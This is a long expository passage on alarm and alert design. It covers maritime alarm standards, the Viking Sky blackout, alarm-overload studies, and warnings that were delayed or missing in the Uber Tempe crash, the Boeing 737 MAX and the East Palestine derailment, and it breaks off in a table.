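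The master can set the watch alarm to one of three modes. "Manual on" keeps it running constantly. "Manual off" turns it off, and some ships have run aground in this mode. "Automatic" turns it on with the autopilot and inhibits it when the autopilot is off, presumably because somebody steering by hand must be awake. Lloyd's Register, a classification society that checks ships against technical rules, told owners that IMO had advised against using the automatic mode. IMO's experts had concluded that using it would breach SOLAS, the main international treaty on ship safety, which requires the watch alarm to operate whenever the ship is under way at sea.

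The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) still bases its technical standard on the 2002 timers. A draft revision, *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2026), incorporates them and takes account of the newer rules for bridge alerts.

### Calling the duty engineer

Many ships run with the engine room unattended, especially at night, so that the engineers can sleep and work by day. SOLAS then requires a machinery alarm to sound in the control room and, through a selector switch, in the cabin of the engineer on duty. It must also sound in the engineers' public rooms, and on the bridge if the officer there needs to know or act. If nobody attends to the alarm locally within a limited time, the system must set off the engineers' alarm, which sounds throughout their accommodation.

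The word "locally" in the SOLAS rule requires somebody to go and look, which prevents the problem described earlier of a half-asleep engineer ending the escalation with one press. IMO's bridge standard treats engine alarms similarly. An officer on the bridge can silence one but cannot acknowledge it, and it sounds again after a set period unless somebody acknowledges it at the proper workplace, such as the engine room.

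SOLAS does not specify how many minutes the limited time should be. A short limit wakes several engineers while the first is still on the way, and a long one may delay the response until it is too late to protect the machinery. Even for a nuisance alarm, the duty engineer must get up and walk to the control room.

### Bridge Alert Management

By 2010 a ship's bridge could have a radar, an electronic chart, an autopilot and several receivers, each with its own sounds and buttons. IMO's *Adoption of Performance Standards for Bridge Alert Management* (2010) sets common rules for this equipment, including four alert priorities, and describes a central display that collects the alerts. IMO recommended that central systems installed from July 2014 meet the standard, and that governments encourage their use.

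| Priority | Condition | Signal | If nobody acknowledges it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emergency alarm | Immediate danger to life, or to the ship and its machinery | Set by IMO's Code on Alerts and Indicators, which has a 2025 edition | Set by the same code |
| Alarm | Needs immediate attention and action | Flashing message and continuing sound | Message and sound continue |
| Warning | Needs immediate attention but no immediate action | Flashing message and brief sound | It repeats or becomes an alarm, normally within five minutes |
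| Caution | Needs more than ordinary attention | Steady message | Nothing, because it needs no acknowledgement |

A warning is therefore third of four priorities on a ship's bridge, whereas in a cockpit it is the highest.

Acknowledging an alarm or warning stops the sound and changes the flashing message to a steady one, which remains until the condition ends. Where an officer can acknowledge an alert depends on what information the decision requires. For danger of collision or grounding, the officer needs to see the radar or chart, so the alert sounds only at the station that displays it. If the message text is enough, the officer can acknowledge the alert from the central display with one press. Officers must acknowledge alarms and warnings one at a time, which prevents them from clearing a whole screen without reading it.

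Silencing is quicker because one press silences every alert on the central display, but the sound of an unacknowledged alarm normally starts again after 30 seconds. *Bridge alert management*, the British test requirements for this equipment, specifies that repeated attempts to silence an alert should not stop the sound from coming back. It allows an officer to silence the sound each time, so an officer can keep an ignored alarm quiet by pressing the button twice a minute.

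Equipment makers can choose whether a warning repeats or becomes an alarm, but it must do one or the other within five minutes. They can also let the user set a shorter time. If the Royal Majesty's GPS receiver had followed this rule, its one-second chirp would have had to sound again within five minutes, and somebody in the chart room would probably have noticed it during the next day and a half.

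Under the standard, one situation should also give no more than one alert where practicable. Otherwise one fault can produce many alerts. Losing satellite signals, for example, can affect the chart display, the radar and the ship's radio transponder at the same time. Before the system shows an alert, it should check whether other equipment has information that could change the alert's priority or make it unnecessary. IEC's *Maritime navigation and radiocommunication equipment and systems* (2018), the detailed test standard, calls this responsibility transfer. It has separate tests for this, for grouping alerts by function, and for combining several alerts into one.

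IMO restricts combined alerts because an officer needs extra time and button presses to find out which alerts they contain. Alerts that IMO requires on the bridge can be combined on one line only if they are of the same kind and priority, and if each also appears separately at its own station. Every new alert in the group makes the combined alert sound again. Officers normally cannot acknowledge the combined alert, so they still have to deal with each alert in it separately.

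If the central display fails, each piece of equipment must still give its own alerts. The display must also record when each alert started, when somebody acknowledged it and when the condition ended, and keep this history for at least 24 hours. None of these requirements applied to Viking Sky's engine control room.

### Alarm limits from process plants

The best-known limits on alarm rates come from refineries and chemical plants. In 1994 an explosion at the Texaco refinery in Milford Haven, Wales, injured 26 people and caused about £48 million in damage. In the last 11 minutes before the explosion, two operators had to recognise, acknowledge and act on 275 alarms, or 25 a minute. British safety inspectors found that there were too many alarms and that they were poorly prioritised.

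The Engineering Equipment and Materials Users Association, a British industry body, later published *EEMUA 191*, a guide to alarm systems. It treats an average of one alarm every ten minutes in steady operation as very likely to be acceptable, and more than one a minute as very likely to be unacceptable. IEC 62682 uses similar figures. Both sets of figures are per operator, because adding screens does not let a person read more.

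Both documents allow alarms to be suppressed under controls. Operators should be able to see a list of every alarm that is shelved, suppressed by design or out of service. Shelving should have a time limit, as in the OPC model. A lasting change to an alarm's limit or delay requires approval and a record, so that the next shift knows about it.

These figures apply only roughly to ships. A plant operator usually sits at a console, while a ship's engineer may also have to repair a pump or inspect machinery, which leaves less attention for alarms. But a large cruise ship may have several engineers on watch to share the alarms. The limits are best used to identify ships with a serious problem, because a rate just below a limit may still be unsafe.

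### The Viking Sky blackout

The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky, Hustadvika, Norway* (2024) describes in detail how an alarm system can fail even when nearly every alarm works. The ship left Tromsø on the evening of 21 March 2019 with 1,374 people on board and a storm forecast. Four diesel generators normally supplied electricity for its propellers, but generator 3 was out of service with a broken turbocharger.

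Each engine drew lubricating oil from a tank beneath it. If the tank held too little, the ship's rolling could expose the mouth of the suction pipe to air, and the oil pressure would collapse. Cruise Industry News' *Viking Sky Report* (2019), citing the investigators' preliminary findings, put the oil level at 28 to 40%, below the 68 to 70% the engine manufacturer recommended.

The first low-level alarm, for generator 2, sounded at 01:11 on 22 March, and the engineer on watch acknowledged it within two seconds. On the morning of 23 March, low-level alarms for generator 4's tank sounded at 05:02 and 07:04, and twice at 09:04. An engineer acknowledged each one, and each cleared within a minute, but nobody added oil during those four hours. The final report records four low-level alarms in that period, while the investigators' interim report, quoted by gCaptain, records 18 low-level and low-volume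 alarms.

The watch from 04:00 to 08:00 had about 50 alarms, and the next had about 150. Of those 150, 88 were tank-sensor warnings that came and went within two minutes, probably because of a brief fault in a shared pressure reference. The low-oil alarms looked much the same. When a reading recovered, the system removed its line from the screen, so an engineer glancing at the display at 09:10 could not see that one tank had set off four alarms since 05:00.

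### Why the engineers did not believe the alarms

The alarms came from remote sensors that the engineers had good reason to distrust. The sensors could measure up to 15 metres of water, but the tanks held only about half a metre of oil, which made the readings more than 30 times as uncertain as they would have been over the full range. An error in the computer model of generator 1's tank took 568 litres off every reading. When the remote readings disagreed with manual measurements, crew and service technicians adjusted a setting until the two matched. This corrected the reading only at that oil level and hid the cause of the error, so the readings soon disagreed again.

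On the day of the accident, the remote system showed 1.9 cubic metres of oil for generator 4, while a manual measurement gave 3.0. The reading behind the alarm was probably much too low, but the alarm was still correct because 3.0 cubic metres was also too little.

Like the students in the second Berlin experiment, the engineers could check whether an alarm was true. They had begun measuring the tank levels by hand once every watch instead of once a day. But they did not know the minimum level, so they had nothing to compare the measurements with. That morning they judged the levels to be normal. The ship management company had not given a minimum to any of the five sister ships, although engineers on one of them had asked the engine manufacturer about it in 2016 and the company knew of the exchange. At 13:17 the crew logged the heavy-weather checklist as complete. One of its 44 items was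 to "optimise" the oil levels, but the company's instructions did not specify the best level.

Any engineer could change an alarm limit, and the system did not record who changed it, when or why. The investigators concluded that the oil levels and alarm settings had probably fallen over time. One reason was cost, since a water leak can force a crew to discard all the oil in a tank, and a fuller tank means a bigger loss. The engineers also believed that their modern engines used very little oil, though the manufacturer's figures were 467 and 635 litres a week for the small and large engines. In the mariners' discussion *The Viking Sky Accident Report Finally Came Out*, one contributor noted that alarm delays had also become longer.

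### How the engines shut down

Separate sensors measured the oil pressure at each engine and controlled its automatic protection. Low pressure raised an alarm and, at a set point, reduced the engine's load. If the pressure became critically low, the system stopped the engine after four seconds. The delay was meant to prevent brief, harmless dips from stopping an engine. But according to MAN, the manufacturer, even briefly exposing the suction pipe to air could keep the pressure down for longer than four seconds.

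At 13:37 generator 4 gave a low-pressure alarm and automatically passed some of its load to the other two. The engineer acknowledged the alarms, the pressure recovered within a minute, and the messages disappeared. At 13:40 generator 1's tank gave a "low low" alarm, the more severe of its two level alarms. It disappeared from the screen within eight seconds. Generator 4 stopped at 13:45 and generator 2 a few seconds later.

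When the ship slowed to below six knots, its stabilising fins retracted automatically and it began to roll more. The engineers restarted generator 2 at 13:56 and put the fins out again. Less than three minutes later, generators 1 and 2 stopped, and the ship lost propulsion and steering.

The shutdowns protected the engines well enough for all three to run again that afternoon. A longer delay might have kept the propellers turning a little longer, but it could also have wrecked the engines beyond restarting. Each engine's protection worked independently and took no account of whether the ship could safely lose that engine. By the time the pressure had fallen, the automation had no good option left, which is why the earlier oil-level alarms mattered so much.

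### A thousand alarms in ten seconds

In the ten seconds after the blackout, the control-room system registered about 1,000 alarms. All had the same priority, so an open refrigerator door ranked equally with an engine shutdown. The system did not group alarms by cause, and it gave alarms for generator 3, which was out of service. When the first engines shut down, the message giving the cause had appeared about eight seconds after the message that the engines had stopped, with around 50 others in between.

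The captain sent a Mayday at 14:00 and dropped both anchors, but they did not hold. The engineers began pumping oil into the tanks at about 14:12. They reconnected generator 2 at 14:22, after earlier attempts failed because they had done the reset steps in the wrong order. Both propulsion motors were running at 14:37, 39 minutes after the blackout. Helicopters lifted 460 passengers off the ship, and the investigators recorded 19 injured passengers.

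The alarm flood's share of the 39 minutes is hard to determine. The investigators thought the alarm design had probably made the engineers less effective, but they also blamed training, because the crew had never practised recovering from a blackout without a standby generator. After the blackout, the engineers mainly used diagrams of the engines and power system instead of the alarm list. There was no sound recording of their discussions in the control room.

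The alarm flood also came too late to explain the accident. The most useful alarms had sounded that morning, when the rate was roughly 12 an hour in the first watch and 38 in the second. Linington (2024), in *Viking Sky near-grounding report*, an article for a seafarers' union, highlights the investigators' concern that almost constant alarms in routine operation make a crew less sensitive to them. Better handling of floods would have helped the engineers recover from the blackout, but to prevent it they needed to trust the level alarm and know the minimum level.

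In an earlier case, the liner Queen Mary 2 lost propulsion in 2010 after an explosion in an electrical compartment. The duty engineer had been accepting about one alarm a minute. About 36 minutes before the explosion, he also accepted alarms indicating a problem in the propulsion system, without acting on them.

### After the accident

Viking Sky's managers issued minimum oil levels and alarm settings, and began keeping a log of every changed limit and inhibited alarm. Engineers must now tell the next watch which alarms are suppressed. A separate screen shows only the alarms that matter in a blackout, and at least twice a year crews practise recovering fully from one without a standby generator.

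The Norwegian Safety Investigation Authority's *Report on loss of propulsion and near grounding of Viking Sky* (2024) recommends that Norway ask IMO for an engine-room alarm standard, because engine rooms have no regulation equivalent to Bridge Alert Management. The Norwegian Maritime Authority's *Response to the NSIA report on the Viking Sky incident* acknowledged that several findings called for action but did not endorse all the recommendations and conclusions. The shipyard rejected the finding that its oil tanks broke SOLAS rules, arguing that a cruise ship of this size would never roll and pitch as far as those rules assume. As The Maritime Executive's *Report Contends Viking Sky Was Non-Compliant and Should Not Have Sailed* (2024) points out, the investigators and the maritime authority agree that the immediate cause was too little oil.

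### What Lloyd's Register measured

Viking Sky's crowded alarm list was not unusual. *Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry* (Schliemann-Haug, 2024) reported on a Lloyd's Register study of 15 ships. Researchers interviewed and surveyed 65 watchkeeping seafarers, spending up to 14 days aboard some ships. They also recorded alerts on the bridges of two sister ships that complied with Bridge Alert Management, and collected more than 12 years of alarm logs for later analysis.

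The seafarers generally found their alarm systems easy to use. Their main complaint was that designers had not allowed for how much a person can handle, which reduced trust in the alarms and led to unsafe habits. The study relied on ships whose owners were willing to take part, and on what seafarers remembered and chose to report.

The second study used logs from 11 ships, covering more than 2,000 days and 40 million events. Lloyd's Register described the results in July 2025 and presented them again in January 2026 as *Effective Alarm Management in the Maritime Industry*. The researchers compared the logs with the process-industry limits in EEMUA 191 and IEC 62682. Fewer than half the ships stayed under 30 alarms an hour, according to Professional Mariner's *New report details practical steps to reduce alarm overload*. That rate is still five times what EEMUA 191 considers comfortable, which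 is one alarm every ten minutes.

Cruise ships had the worst alarm overload. In Lloyd's Register's *How the maritime industry can address alarm fatigue* (2025), one large cruise ship averaged 105 alarms an hour and another averaged 77. Engineers on the first ship had estimated 22 an hour. They may have stopped noticing most alarms or counted only those they thought worth answering. Either way, estimates from interviews could be far too low. The highest peak was 4,691 alarms in ten minutes, nearly eight a second, and some alarm floods lasted for days.

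On ships with unattended engine rooms, alarms interrupted about 63% of rest periods between 10 p.m. and 6 a.m., which defeats much of the purpose of leaving the engine room unattended.

Crews responded by suppressing alarms themselves. During one cruise ship's departure, the log recorded 106 alarms, but researchers observing it counted only 42. The watchkeeper silenced 34 of those 42 as repetitive, irrelevant or illogical. The 64 that the researchers did not count had either gone unnoticed among simultaneous alarms or come from conditions that the watchkeeper had silenced earlier without acknowledging them. On that system, silencing an alarm without acknowledging it suppressed its sound indefinitely. The 30-second rule for the bridge prevents this. Some crews also physically bypassed alarm circuits, which can leave no trace in the software.

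The studies covered only eleven ships, too few to represent the world fleet, and the published summaries do not suggest that Lloyd's Register chose them at random. The 40 million events cannot all be alarms, because they average about 20,000 for each day of data, while even the busiest cruise ships averaged no more than 2,600 alarms a day. The alarm rates also do not measure how often overloaded crews missed something important. Lloyd's Register has an interest in the results because it sells advice on alarm management and, as Viking Sky's classification society, had approved the ship's design. But the rates come from the ships' own logs and are so far above the limits that a moderate bias would not change the overall finding.

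### Fewer alarms, and the proof each removal needs

One reason to remove alarms is that human attention is limited. Schliemann-Haug argues that computers have improved quickly while human abilities have hardly changed, so human abilities now limit how many alarms a ship can usefully have. Each alarm may have been added for a good reason, but the engineer receives all of them together. A few alarms also cause much of the load. On average, the ten most frequent alarms on a ship produced nearly 39% of the total.

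On one large cruise ship, Lloyd's Register and the crew worked through the ten most frequent alarms and cut the total by 21% in the first week. Lloyd's Register put this reduction at 101,925 alarms over six months, which implies an original total of about 485,000. Further work removed another 121,600, bringing the reduction to about 46%. The crew did this mainly by correcting valve installations, replacing faulty sensors and tuning equipment. The remaining alarms would still average about 60 an hour, twice the limit that Lloyd's Register used.

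Repairing a sensor removes false alarms without hiding any real ones, so hardly anyone objects to it. People disagree about what to do when alarms are still too frequent after repairs and most of them are accurate. Designers can inhibit alarms, lower their priority or combine them, but each step might remove a prompt that somebody needs. IMO's restrictions on combined alerts reflect that concern.

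Alarm counts alone are not enough to decide whether to suppress an alarm like Viking Sky's low-oil-level alarm. It sounded often in bad weather, cleared by itself, and led to no action from the crew. By those measures it was a nuisance alarm, and a designer might also have argued that it was unnecessary because a separate alarm covered low oil pressure.

To test that argument, the designer would have to compare how long the response takes with how much time the other alarm leaves. After the blackout, the crew added 10.8 cubic metres of oil to the three tanks. The ship's one pump for transferring clean oil to them could move 10 cubic metres an hour, so adding that much would take about 65 minutes. The first low-pressure alarm that day came eight minutes before an engine stopped, enough time to pump about 1.3 cubic metres. A smaller top-up might have been enough, but the crew would have had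 little time left to find the cause. The 05:02 level alarm came almost nine hours before the first shutdown.

The same test gives a different result for generator 3. Its engine was not running, so a low oil level required no action until the repair was finished. The crew could have taken that alarm out of service, as long as the procedure for restarting the engine included restoring it. Somebody needed to close the refrigerator door, but not an engineer dealing with a blackout, so its alarm could have had a lower priority or gone to the galley.

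## Warnings held back to avoid stops, cost or delay, 2018 to 2023

At Uber, Boeing and the American freight railway Norfolk Southern, an important warning came too late or not at all. Uber's automated test cars waited one second before emergency braking, without alerting the person at the wheel, because Uber was worried about false alarms. Boeing knew for more than a year that a cockpit alert did not work on most 737 MAX aircraft, and put off the repair until a planned software update. Norfolk Southern's trackside detectors signaled a crew to stop only when a wheel bearing's temperature passed a high limit. In February 2023, the first reading above that limit came just before a bearing failed at East Palestine, Ohio.

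Each arrangement spared its owner some needless stops, work or delay, but that alone does not show why the owner chose it. The evidence of a commercial or schedule motive is much stronger for some decisions than for others.

### Six seconds in Tempe

At 9:58 p.m. on 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crosswalk. The car was a Volvo XC90 to which Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had added its own sensors and driving software. An operator sat in the driver's seat to watch the road and take over in an emergency. The table uses the timeline from the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), which investigators built from the car's data. The car first detected her with radar and then with lidar, which measures distance with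 laser light.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Classification | Predicted path or action |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Vehicle | No path predicted |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | 44.8 | Vehicle | Moving along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | 44.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown | Switches between stationary and moving along the left lane |
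| 2.6 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | 44.6 | Bicycle | Moving along the left lane |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's lane; software plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path; one-second suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | Bicycle | Suppression ends; alert sounds; software plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | | Operator turns the steering wheel |

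The sensors detected Herzberg early enough, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian or predicted that she would cross. It predicted an object's path from its past positions and a typical goal for its class. It normally assigned a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane the goal of following that lane. It assigned no goal to an unknown object and therefore treated it as stationary.

Whenever the software changed its classification of an object, it discarded the object's past positions. After each change, it had no record that Herzberg had been walking across the road. It therefore predicted that she would stay where she was or travel along the next lane, neither of which would have brought her in front of the car.

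Uber's designers had not programmed the system to assign pedestrians the goal of crossing a road away from a crosswalk. IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* makes the stronger claim that the system could not classify anyone as a pedestrian unless they were near a crosswalk. But according to the NTSB, the software could predict a crossing elsewhere if it had continuously classified the person as a pedestrian. Uber had good reason to expect jaywalkers, because its cars had driven this route about 50,000 times, operators told investigators that they routinely met them, and Uber's own training course included them.

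### Why the braking waited

Uber's software treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (about 0.71 g) or increasing the braking faster than 5 metres per second cubed, a rate engineers call jerk. It then began what Uber called action suppression, holding back the planned braking for one second while it checked whether the hazard was real and looked for another path. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car gave no alert when the suppression began.

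If the danger remained after one second and braking within those limits could still prevent the collision, the car braked up to the limits. If braking within them could not prevent it, the car sounded an alert and started to slow gradually. It did not brake hard just to make an unavoidable collision less severe, although the Volvo's brakes could have slowed it at an average of about 0.92 g on that road.

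Uber told the NTSB that it had added the delay because it was concerned that false alarms could make the car perform extreme manoeuvres for no reason. Needless braking affects safety as well as comfort, because a car that brakes hard when the road ahead is clear may be hit from behind. In the 18 months before the crash, Uber's cars had 37 crashes and incidents in automated mode, and in 25 of them another vehicle ran into the back of the test car. The NTSB did not attribute those collisions to needless braking. Ford has since faced a similar trade-off over how its cars respond to stationary vehicles.

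The NTSB accepted that briefly suppressing a manoeuvre could be reasonable in a system still under development. It objected to combining that delay with a design that did not brake when a crash was unavoidable, because together they left the operator as almost the only protection.

By a rough calculation from the recorded speeds, the car was about 22 metres from the point of impact when the delay began. If it had started braking then, within Uber's limits, it would have hit Herzberg at an estimated 30 to 35 mph instead of 39. With the faster build-up of braking that Uber allowed after the crash, the speed would have been about 22 or 23 mph. Much of the benefit of removing the delay therefore depended on also allowing more sudden braking.

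### The Volvo systems that were off

The XC90 came from the factory with a forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, both able to detect pedestrians and cyclists. They switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because Uber's radars used the same frequencies as Volvo's, so each system might misread the other's signals, and because the brake controller could not choose between conflicting commands from the two systems.

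Volvo later simulated the crash with its own systems on, using 20 variations of Herzberg's speed and direction. The warning sounded 2.5 seconds before the original moment of impact, and automatic braking began 1.4 seconds before it. The car avoided her in 17 variations and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. These results come from the manufacturer and assume perfect sensors. The car was also travelling at 43 mph, about the highest speed for which Volvo had designed the pedestrian function. But Thatcham Research, a British testing organisation, repeated the crash on a closed course with a dummy, and the standard XC90 either avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

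In the simulation, Volvo's system began braking only 0.2 seconds before Uber's software detected an emergency, so much of the difference in outcome came from what each system did next. The NTSB concluded that switching off Volvo's systems without fully replacing their functions had increased the risk of testing on public roads.

### Whether the car alerted the operator

The operator was streaming a television show on her phone. She looked down about six seconds before the crash and looked up about one second before it. The alert sounded 0.8 seconds after she looked up, too late to help. An alert at the start of the suppression would have made little difference, because she looked up on her own about 0.2 seconds later. To help her, the system would have had to sound the alert when it first detected the object, or base it on where she was looking. The NTSB estimated that an attentive operator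 would have had two to four seconds to see Herzberg and start to respond.

The published accounts of the alert seem to conflict. The NTSB's *Preliminary Report*, issued in May 2018, states that the system "is not designed to alert the operator" and, citing Uber, that emergency braking was not enabled while the computer was driving. The final report describes an alert 0.2 seconds before impact and states that emergency braking was available in some circumstances.

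The two accounts agree that the software neither braked nor alerted anyone when it first recognised the emergency. The preliminary wording is too broad, because a second later the system was designed to brake hard if that could prevent the crash, and otherwise to give an alert and slow gradually. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, a technical document from the same investigation, describes both responses. The NTSB had warned that its preliminary information was subject to correction, and it also revised the moment of recognition from 1.3 to 1.2 seconds before impact.

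News stories based on the preliminary report added to the confusion. Fortune (2018) wrote that Uber disabled Volvo's automatic braking to reduce erratic behaviour, but investigators had given that reason for disabling Uber's own emergency manoeuvres. Streetsblog's *How Uber's Self-Driving System Failed to Brake and Avoid Killing Elaine Herzberg* (2018) said the car used Volvo software to detect objects, but the sensors and software that did this were Uber's. These mistakes matter because the car had two separate automatic braking systems, and Uber restricted them for different reasons.

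### What Uber wanted, and what the NTSB blamed

Uber described its concern about false alarms to investigators. It also gave them operational reasons for a separate decision, made about five months before the crash, to go from two operators per car to one. It told the NTSB that this let it increase the number of test cars, and that a new tablet had made the second operator's job of recording events simple enough for one person to do both jobs. The change also removed a second observer, who might have objected to the operator's phone use.

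Claims about comfort and internal deadlines come from the press. The Information, a technology news site, reported in 2018, citing anonymous sources, that Uber had tuned its software to react less to possible false alarms, and linked this to the aim of a comfortable ride. Matousek and Bort, citing employees and internal documents, reported in *Uber employees say the company's autonomous driving unit used this strange term* in Business Insider that Uber's self-driving unit had turned off emergency braking partly to impress the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, on a demonstration ride planned for around April 2018.

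Both claims are consistent with what Uber told investigators, because a car that brakes for no reason is both dangerous and unpleasant to ride in. But the NTSB did not list a comfort target or the demonstration ride among the causes of the crash, so the deadline is still supported only by press reports citing unnamed sources.

The NTSB found that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the automated system because her phone distracted her. The contributing factors it listed were Uber's inadequate risk assessment, poor oversight of operators and lack of measures against complacency, Herzberg's crossing away from a crosswalk, and Arizona's weak oversight of testing. The NTSB discussed action suppression in its analysis but did not name it in the probable cause statement. It concluded in a separate finding that not braking when a crash was unavoidable had increased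 the risk.

Uber could have fixed its weak oversight of operators more easily than its other weaknesses. A camera already filmed the operator, who spent 34% of her driving time on public roads that evening looking down towards the phone. On the previous lap, she had looked down for 26.5 seconds straight on the same stretch of road. Supervisors seldom watched the recordings, but between April 2017 and February 2018 they had caught 18 operators breaking the phone policy and dismissed nine of them. Uber therefore knew that an operator it relied on during the one-second suppression might not be looking.

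### What Uber changed

Uber stopped testing on public roads the day after the crash and resumed in December 2018. By then it had shortened the action suppression delay to less than a second, tested the effect, and then removed action suppression. The car would now brake hard even if that could only make a crash less severe, and Uber raised the jerk limit from 5 to 20 metres per second cubed. Uber also moved its radars to another frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for conflicting brake commands, so that Volvo's warning and braking could stay on.

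The software now kept an object's past positions when its classification changed, and it allowed for pedestrians crossing anywhere. When Uber ran the data from the crash through a version from September 2018, the software classified Herzberg correctly 4.5 seconds before the original impact and began braking more than four seconds before it.

Two operators again rode in each car. A new camera system sounded a chime and sent a report to a supervisor if the operator in the driver's seat looked away for several seconds.

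Uber told the NTSB that removing the delay had not increased false alarms. That result came from cars driving no faster than 25 mph on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh, so it does not show what would have happened at 45 mph in Tempe. The improved tracking may also have helped keep false alarms down. In signal detection theory terms, the delay had reduced false alarms but increased misses, while better tracking could reduce both.

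### An alert that most 737 MAX aircraft lacked

An aircraft's angle of attack (AOA) is the angle between its wings and the oncoming air. If this angle becomes too large, the wings lose lift and the aircraft stalls. The Boeing 737 MAX has a vane on each side of the nose to measure the angle, and a message reading "AOA DISAGREE" should appear in the cockpit if their readings differ by more than 10 degrees for more than 10 seconds. This comparison was especially useful on the MAX because a new function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), could push the nose down based on the reading from a single vane.

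False readings from one angle-of-attack vane repeatedly triggered MCAS, the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic nose-down system, on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people. The same fault occurred on Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, which crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. Neither crew had a working alert to show that the plane's two vanes disagreed.

Boeing intended the alert to be standard, as it had been on the previous generation of 737s since 2006. But on more than 80% of MAX aircraft it could not appear, because the software showed it only if the airline had bought an optional dial, the AOA indicator. The US House Transportation Committee traced how this happened in its final report on the aircraft.

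In January 2014, Boeing and its software supplier, now called Collins Aerospace, agreed on a requirement that linked the alert to the dial. Collins later asked for clarification, and in November Boeing answered that the two should be separate. In early 2015, Collins delivered two versions that kept them separate. In May 2015, Boeing reported that the alert could appear at the same time as a flag showing that one side of the aircraft had no valid sensor input. Boeing wanted the alert withheld in that situation because a disagreement with an invalid reading meant nothing.

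In July 2015, Collins fixed the meaningless alerts by making the software check that the dial was on the screen before showing the alert. This meant that the alert once again worked only on aircraft with the dial. Boeing tested the new software that month and did not notice this. Fewer than 20% of the MAX aircraft delivered before the Lion Air crash had the dial.

The change inhibited the alert under the wrong condition. The software should have checked whether both sensors were valid, but it checked for a dial that most customers had not bought. A single test on a simulated aircraft without the dial, with the two vanes set 15 degrees apart, would have exposed the mistake. In *737 MAX Updates* (2019), Boeing denied having deactivated the alert "intentionally or otherwise", and the record of the software changes supports that denial as far as the original fault is concerned.

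### The decision to wait until 2020

Boeing deliberately delayed fixing the fault after discovering it. In August 2017, three months after the MAX entered service, it sent its supplier a problem report about the link. Engineers, pilots and crew-operations specialists reviewed the issue. In September, Boeing decided to correct it in 2020, in a software update timed for the launch of a larger model, the MAX 10. A Boeing employee authorised to do certification work for the FAA agreed to the plan.

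Boeing also drafted a notice to airlines but never sent it. It kept delivering aircraft without a working alert, and in August 2018 it produced a manual for Lion Air that described and illustrated the alert as if it worked. The Los Angeles Times (2019) reported that airlines and the FAA learned of the problem only after the Lion Air crash. A Reuters story in Insurance Journal (2019) reported that an FAA official put the delay in telling the agency at 13 months, ending in November 2018. The delay was about 15 months if counted from the August 2017 problem report in the committee's account.

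Boeing argued that the alert did not matter for safety. In a statement in Runway Girl Network's *Press Statement*, the company said that the alert and the dial "provide supplemental information only", and that pilots' procedures relied on other instruments. Boeing's 2017 review had judged the fault acceptable until the next planned update of the display software. The company said its senior managers had not known about the fault before the crash.

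The FAA agreed that the aircraft did not need the alert to meet safety regulations. But its acting administrator, Dan Elwell, told the committee in July 2019 that once the alert was part of the approved design, every MAX Boeing built had to have a working one. Boeing could have applied to remove the alert from the design. Leaving it in the manual when the aircraft lacked it was worse than either option, because a pilot who saw no message could reasonably conclude that the vanes agreed.

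The schedule motive is documented, since Boeing tied the repair to another product's timetable, but a cost motive for this delay is an inference. The committee found records of cost pressure elsewhere in the programme. In a 2013 entry in a Boeing database, employees proposed dropping the name MCAS because any new term would add the cost of changing manuals and training. In an email that year, the chief project engineer listed the outcome of a study on the FAA's crew-alerting rule among the threats to keeping pilot training short and free of simulator sessions. These records make it plausible that Boeing also wanted to avoid the expense of a separate software update, but neither concerns the disagreement alert.

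### What the alert could have prevented

A working alert would have been most likely to prevent the Lion Air crash on the flight before it. Mechanics in Denpasar had just installed a refurbished vane that read about 21 degrees too high, more than twice the alert's limit. MCAS pushed the nose down on that flight too, but the crew controlled the aircraft and landed in Jakarta. They reported other symptoms to maintenance staff. With a working alert, they could have reported that the two vanes disagreed, which would have pointed mechanics much more directly to the faulty part.

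The House Transportation Committee counted the missing alert as one of three missed opportunities to find the bad vane before flight 610 took off. The other two were a test at the workshop that had refurbished the vane and a check when mechanics fitted it. Indonesia's accident investigators listed the missing alert as one of nine contributing factors, along with MCAS's reliance on a single sensor. They did not treat it as the cause of the nose-down commands, and a working alert would not have stopped those commands.

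The alert would probably have been less useful to the Ethiopian crew. Their vane failed shortly after take-off on the flight that crashed, so no earlier crew could have reported it. The message would have appeared while the pilots were already dealing with a stall warning and conflicting airspeeds. It might have helped them understand the cause, but the flight lasted only six minutes.

The alert was also useful to mechanics on the ground, which Boeing overlooked when it argued that pilots did not need it to fly the aircraft. In the 2017 review, Boeing apparently considered what a crew would do on seeing the message, and the other instruments may have been enough for that. But an alert that requires no action in flight can still help a mechanic find a fault overnight and prevent an accident on the next flight.

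### Bearing temperatures at East Palestine

Each end of a railway axle turns in a bearing, which heats up as it fails and can eventually cause the axle to break. American railways place infrared detectors beside the track to measure the temperature of every bearing on a passing train. No federal rule set the alarm limits or the distance between detectors, so each railway chose its own.

Shortly before 9 p.m. on 3 February 2023, 38 cars of Norfolk Southern train 32N derailed in East Palestine after a bearing on the 23rd car failed. Several of them carried hazardous materials, and a fire broke out. Three days later, crews released and burned vinyl chloride from five tank cars. The NTSB published the readings for the failed bearing from the last three detectors on the route, given as degrees above the surrounding air temperature.

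| Detector | Distance from the previous one | Bearing temperature above air | Who received an alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sebring | | 38°F | Nobody |
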